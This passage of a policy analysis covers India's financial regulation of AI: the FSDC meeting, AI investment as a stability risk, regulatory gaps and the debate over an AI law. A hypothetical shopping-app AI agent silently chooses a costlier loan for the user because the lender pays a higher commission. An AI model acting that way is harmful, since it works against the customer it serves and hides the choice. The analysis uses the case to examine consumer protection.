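The ministry's statement, which Business Standard quotes at length, records a decision to "strengthen the inter-regulatory coordination for wider development of the financial sector". Indian PSU's report on the council's previous meeting, *Union Minister Nirmala Sitharaman Chairs 29th Meeting*, has almost the same sentence in its subheading. The council had already made this promise before the speech, so the speech probably had little to do with the decision. The stated aim of developing the financial sector is also wider and vaguer than closing gaps in the oversight of AI.

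That previous meeting was on 10 June 2025, according to The Tribune's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman chairs 29th FSDC meeting in Mumbai*, so more than 16 months had passed. The RBI's FREE-AI report, the government's guidelines on AI and Sitharaman's speech all came out in that interval. Citing geopolitical tensions and global uncertainty, she now urged the council to meet more often, on a schedule fixed in advance. On a quarterly schedule, it would have met five times between the two meetings.

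This was the meeting's most useful outcome for AI, though she did not give AI as the reason. A council without powers of its own depends on its members having to report back to each other. But neither news report gives a number of meetings or a date for the next one. It is also odd for a chair to urge her own council to meet.

The council also reviewed the financial sector's defences against cyberattacks and "took note" of a Financial Sector Cyber Security Strategy. A group of financial regulators and cybersecurity agencies had drawn it up with the Finance Ministry and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). This was coordination between two of the four groups Sitharaman had named, and it began long before her speech. The council had considered such a strategy at its June 2025 meeting, partly in response to an international assessment of India's financial system, according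 to Hello Banker's *29th Meeting of Financial Stability and Development Council (FSDC)*.

Neither report describes the strategy's contents, and taking note of it does not commit anyone to a deadline. The members also discussed how to protect critical information infrastructure and improve cybersecurity at regional rural banks, which are among the banks least able to install urgent fixes. They met two days after the PHP emergency, which the two outlets' accounts of the ministry's statement do not mention.

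The council discussed Sitharaman's September demands for coordination, in general terms, and cybersecurity, in some detail. It also discussed tokenisation, which she had linked to the digital rupee. The reports mention no discussion of circuit breakers, human oversight, boards that understand their AI or a customer's chance to appeal, and no decision on which authority is responsible for what. Members may have discussed some of these without the ministry recording it. The RBI was also already working on several of them alone, and issued its final guidance on models six weeks later. But the division of responsibilities most needed a meeting like this one, because no single regulator can decide it for the others.

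### An AI boom is a different risk

The statement lists the "AI boom" as a financial threat, alongside geopolitical uncertainty and rising bond yields. The boom is a surge of investment, and it could hurt an Indian company that has never used AI. In September, Sitharaman had talked instead about what criminals, banks and AI systems might do.

The best guide to what the council meant is probably a remark that Anuradha Thakur, the Economic Affairs Secretary, made 19 days before she attended the meeting. She said that heavy government borrowing and growing investment in AI were increasing worldwide demand for capital and pushing up its cost, according to Business Standard's *AI driving up global bond yields, a worry for EMs* (2026). A company building data centres in Texas competes with a steelmaker in Odisha for the same savings. If this competition raises interest rates by one percentage point,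 the steelmaker pays ₹1 crore more each year on borrowing of ₹100 crore (₹1 billion).

The boom could also end suddenly. Investors who lose money on American technology shares may sell Indian shares and bonds to raise cash. Nageswaran, who was also at the meeting, had spoken of a "bubble" in AI in August.

Banks and regulators prepare for such shocks with more capital and larger reserves, and having a person review loan decisions does not help. The two kinds of risk overlap if a bust drives an AI supplier out of business, because banks that rely on its models would lose access to them even if they had tested them carefully.

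Three weeks before the meeting, RBI governor Malhotra had come closer to the speech's concerns, warning that cyberattacks and technological failures increasingly threaten financial stability (Business Today, *‘Next financial crisis may not start in a bank’*, 2026). The council dealt with that threat in its review of cyber defences, but it seems to have treated AI mainly as an investment matter.

### A loan inside a shopping app

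Sitharaman had also warned about financial activities on the boundary between sectors. Suppose Meena opens a shopping app to buy a washing machine for ₹24,000. The app's AI agent offers to spread the cost over a year. It reads her purchase history, picks one of five lenders and, once she taps "yes", completes the application. One lender charges 18 per cent a year and pays the app a commission of 1 per cent of the loan. Another charges 26 per cent and pays 4 per cent. If the agent picks the second lender, the app earns ₹720 more and Meena pays about ₹1,100 more in interest.

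| Matter | Authority | What it can act on | What it cannot easily reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | RBI | The lender, and through it the app that works for it | An agent that has no contract with the lender |
| Competition | Competition Commission of India | A powerful app that shuts out rival lenders | Bad advice from an app with little market power |
| Personal data | Data Protection Board | Use of Meena's purchase history without valid consent | An expensive loan that used her data lawfully |
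| Security | CERT-In | A break-in at the app or the lender | Harm without a break-in |

The RBI's 2025 directions on digital lending address the commission problem most directly. They require an app that works with several lenders to show the borrower every matching offer, with its cost, and forbid the app from pushing any one of them. An agent that silently picks the 26 per cent loan would break that rule, and the lender would be responsible. The agent could still recommend an offer, as long as Meena saw the alternatives first.

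Suppose that Meena, instead of using the app's agent, tells a general-purpose assistant from a foreign AI company to buy the machine and spread the cost. The assistant fills in the lender's ordinary web form, as she would have done herself. It acts for her and has no contract with any lender, so the RBI has no regulated entity to hold responsible for its choice of loan. If the AI company secretly takes money from lenders for sending them customers, the Central Consumer Protection Authority might treat this as an unfair trade practice, but that authority was not among the four groups in Sitharaman's list. This is the clearest gap, and it will grow as more people let assistants shop for them.

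In other cases, two authorities ask lenders for different things. The RBI advises lenders to keep the records needed to reconstruct a model's decision. Data protection law requires companies to erase personal data once they no longer need it, unless another law requires them to keep it. The RBI's guidance on models is advice, so it may not count as such a law. A lender could therefore face a complaint to the data board for keeping Meena's record, but without the record it might be unable to explain its decision on her loan. The RBI could remove the conflict by making the record compulsory.

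The RBI might also prefer an app to work with a few carefully checked lenders, while the Competition Commission might see this as shutting out other lenders. In a 2018 telecoms case, the Supreme Court held that the commission had to wait until the telecoms regulator had settled the technical questions. A complaint about Meena's app could similarly wait for the RBI, with neither body acting in the meantime.

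A break-in would create overlapping reporting duties. The lender would have to report it to CERT-In within six hours and, once the 2025 data protection rules fully apply, send the data board a detailed report within 72 hours. The RBI would expect a separate report. Filing three reports is a burden during an attack, because the same few people have to write them and stop the intruder.

Most of this needs no new law. The authorities could agree in writing who leads on each type of complaint, accept a single incident report, and promise to forward cases that reach the wrong office. Meena would then need to contact only one of them. The foreign assistant is a harder problem, because an agreement between regulators cannot give them authority that none of them has.

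### What an industry body can add

The RBI hopes that the industry will fill some of the gaps itself. In May 2024 it issued a framework for self-regulatory organisations in fintech. Pankaj Chaudhary, a junior finance minister, cited the framework in Parliament in July 2026 as one of the government's main measures, according to *Govt Bolsters Fintech Ecosystem with New Regulatory Frameworks*. The first organisation the RBI recognised was the Fintech Association for Consumer Empowerment. The second, which Malhotra announced at the Fest on 10 September 2026, is the Unified Fintech Forum.

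The forum used to be the Digital Lenders Association of India. It had 118 members at the end of June, including lenders, companies that find borrowers for them, technology suppliers and credit bureaus, according to IANS's *RBI recognises Unified Fintech Forum as 2nd self-regulatory organisation for fintech sector* (2026). The RBI expects the forum to help resolve disputes as well as enforce standards. The main attraction of the arrangement is that some members are companies the RBI does not supervise directly.

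The forum could, for example, write a code of conduct for AI agents that arrange loans. Members would have to disclose commissions, rank offers by total cost and log the reasons for the agent's choices. Staff could pose as borrowers to test the agents. People who run lending apps know the industry's tricks better than most inspectors do, and they could update the code within weeks when the technology changes.

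But an SRO is a private body, and joining one is voluntary. Its heaviest sanction in practice is expulsion, and an expelled company can stay in business unless its partner lenders or the RBI act against it. With two SROs, a company may also be able to choose the more lenient one. The forum's president co-founded the lender FlexiLoans, and its executive committee includes people from MobiKwik, Lendingkart and BharatPe, so its leaders may have to discipline their own companies. The foreign AI company behind Meena's assistant has no reason to join. An SRO can improve the behaviour of companies that want the RBI's goodwill, but the worst offenders are unlikely to be among them.

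### Guidelines that rely on existing law

India's general policy on AI is also mostly voluntary. MeitY published the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. Their recommendations cover six areas of governance, and their seven principles come from the RBI's FREE-AI committee, so "innovation over restraint" became a principle for the whole economy. Six weeks later the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that existing laws and industry regulators could deal with AI, and that India did not need a single law for all sectors at that stage. It cited the Information Technology Act and data protection law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

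This approach depends heavily on coordination, because every industry has its own regulator and the gaps lie between them. Adgully's *MeitY extends deadline for AI governance guidelines feedback* describes a draft of the guidelines that proposed a permanent committee of ministries to issue joint guidance and align existing rules. The final version kept the idea as an "AI Governance Group". Such a group could suit Sitharaman's purpose better than the FSDC, since three of the four authorities in Meena's case deal with the whole economy, not just finance.

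Existing law has worked fairly quickly against deepfakes. In February 2026 the government amended its rules for online platforms to define AI-generated content, and platforms now have three hours to remove it once a court or competent authority flags it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). The government did this without a new Act. But the three hours don't begin until somebody flags a video, and fake endorsements by Sitharaman were still circulating in August. The amendment also concerns what people see and hear, so it would not help Meena, whose agent showed her nothing false but chose the wrong loan.

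### From "not needed" to a promised law

The government changed its position on an AI law before Sitharaman spoke. On 3 July Krishnan said that existing rules had been adequate so far but that "the time has come to look at a separate legislation", The Pioneer reported. His minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had said something similar in June. The reports of Sitharaman's September speech do not mention an AI law, and there is no evidence that the speech affected the policy.

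On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, with safety as its most important subject. He said that legislation alone could not govern AI and wanted a "techno-legal solution", meaning technical safeguards as well as legal duties, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He also expected the industry to take primary responsibility for the risks. Sitharaman held a similar view of who should act, but she had also complained that the companies were leaving society to deal with the consequences. Asking them to take responsibility addresses that complaint only if somebody can penalise them for failing to do so.

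Vaishnaw went further on 23 October, the day of the FSDC meeting, saying that the risks of AI now justified a law and more regulation. He named banking, finance and insurance among the industries adopting it quickly. EconoTimes notes that he gave no date for the paper, proposed no specific duties for those industries and did not explain the change of position.

By 6 December the consultation paper was four weeks late. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. A draft bill and then a vote in Parliament usually follow a consultation paper, so India had no government bill on AI. Krishnan had declined in July to guess when a law might arrive.

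### The case for a law

Indian commentators responded to the speech within days, and several wanted more than Sitharaman had asked for. Patralekha Chatterjee opened *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents* (2026) with Sitharaman's warning and interviewed Prashant Mali, a Mumbai lawyer who specialises in AI and privacy. Mali accepts that India may not be building frontier models but says it "can certainly become the victim of one". He argues that regulating what AI says is no longer enough and that the law "must regulate what AI can autonomously do".

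In the case of Meena's loan, a rule about what AI says would require the agent to describe the loan truthfully. A rule about what AI can do by itself would determine whether the agent may sign a credit agreement, up to what amount, and how she can cancel. The second rule would protect her even if she never read the description, which is realistic, since people use agents to avoid reading such things.

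Mali's proposal has a practical difficulty, because what a model can do depends on what people connect it to. A model that is harmless when drafting a letter becomes risky once it has access to a bank account. A law that listed dangerous models would soon be out of date and would burden many harmless uses. It would work better to attach duties to what an agent is permitted to do. Anyone offering an agent that can borrow or pay on a customer's behalf would have to cap the amounts, keep a log and provide a way to stop the agent, whichever model it runs on.

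Such a law would also cover the foreign assistant, because Parliament could place those duties on any company that offers an agent to people in India, which the RBI cannot do. The law could also give refused borrowers a right to have a different person decide again, which the RBI's guidance leaves out. The European Union's AI Act is a partial precedent, because it treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk and gives those affected by decisions based on it a right to an explanation.

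Two other proposals concern the companies that make the models. The guidelines relied largely on voluntary measures, but Balaraman Ravindran, the computer scientist who chaired the committee that drafted them, now wants independent checks on AI systems and tiered access, which would limit who can use the most powerful agents. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (2026), he and Jayat Joshi blame rogue behaviour by agents on unchecked training.

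The Hindustan Times opinion piece *Preventing a Jurassic Park moment for AI* (2026) favours making AI companies liable for the harm their products cause, as companies in other industries are. This spares the government the expense of watching every system, since a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. Liability suits ordinary losses, such as a thousand customers being overcharged for loans, provided that the customers can prove what the agent did, which again requires a log.

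### The case against, and some replies

The best starting point for opponents of an AI law is still the government's own argument from December 2025 that India already has laws on fraud, data and consumer protection, and that financial regulators can write rules faster than Parliament. This is largely true in finance, where the RBI could already require explanations and a second decision for refused borrowers without an AI law. The argument fails where no regulator has authority over the company, as with the foreign assistant, and a law could be limited to those cases.

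Another worry is that a law would be out of date by the time it came into force. MeitY recently gave this worry some support when it held back even a consultation paper because the models had changed. But waiting for AI to stop changing may delay a law for a very long time. Parliament can write the lasting rules into the Act, such as who is liable and what a customer may demand, and leave the technical limits to regulators, as Indian banking law already does.

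That solution gives officials a lot of discretion, so it matters whether the law also binds them. Pattanaik (2026) argues in *From Guidelines to Law* that the content of an Indian AI law matters more than its passage, and that the law should hold the state to the same standard as business. A complaint through the government's own 1930 helpline can lead a bank to freeze an account, and a mistaken freeze keeps a family from its money whether a bank's model or a public system caused it. Pattanaik also wants India to borrow Europe's focus on high-risk uses and learn from its setbacks. One came in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. India could avoid a similar delay by publishing the standards first.

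Many in India also fear that regulation will slow innovation and make the country miss its chance to become an AI power. Chatterjee replies that neglecting safety can also hinder adoption, because failures matter more as systems become more autonomous. She is probably right about payments and loans, where one widely publicised disaster could put customers off agents for years. Her reply is weaker for small companies, which may run out of money waiting for approval before any disaster occurs. A law that exempted agents below a modest spending limit would spare most of these companies the wait, but if the limit were too high, it would leave Meena's ₹24,000 loan unprotected.

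The hardest objection to an Indian AI law is that India could not easily enforce it abroad. India can fine a local company or order it to stop, but it has little control over how a laboratory in California trains its next model. The Business Standard column *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026) insists that India cannot be a bystander to superintelligence. An Indian law could require banks to buy only independently tested models, but it could not stop a company from training a dangerous one and selling it elsewhere. Vaishnaw has urged the leading AI countries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. This is a sensible request given India's limited power over foreign developers, but without inspectors India would still have to trust what the companies report.
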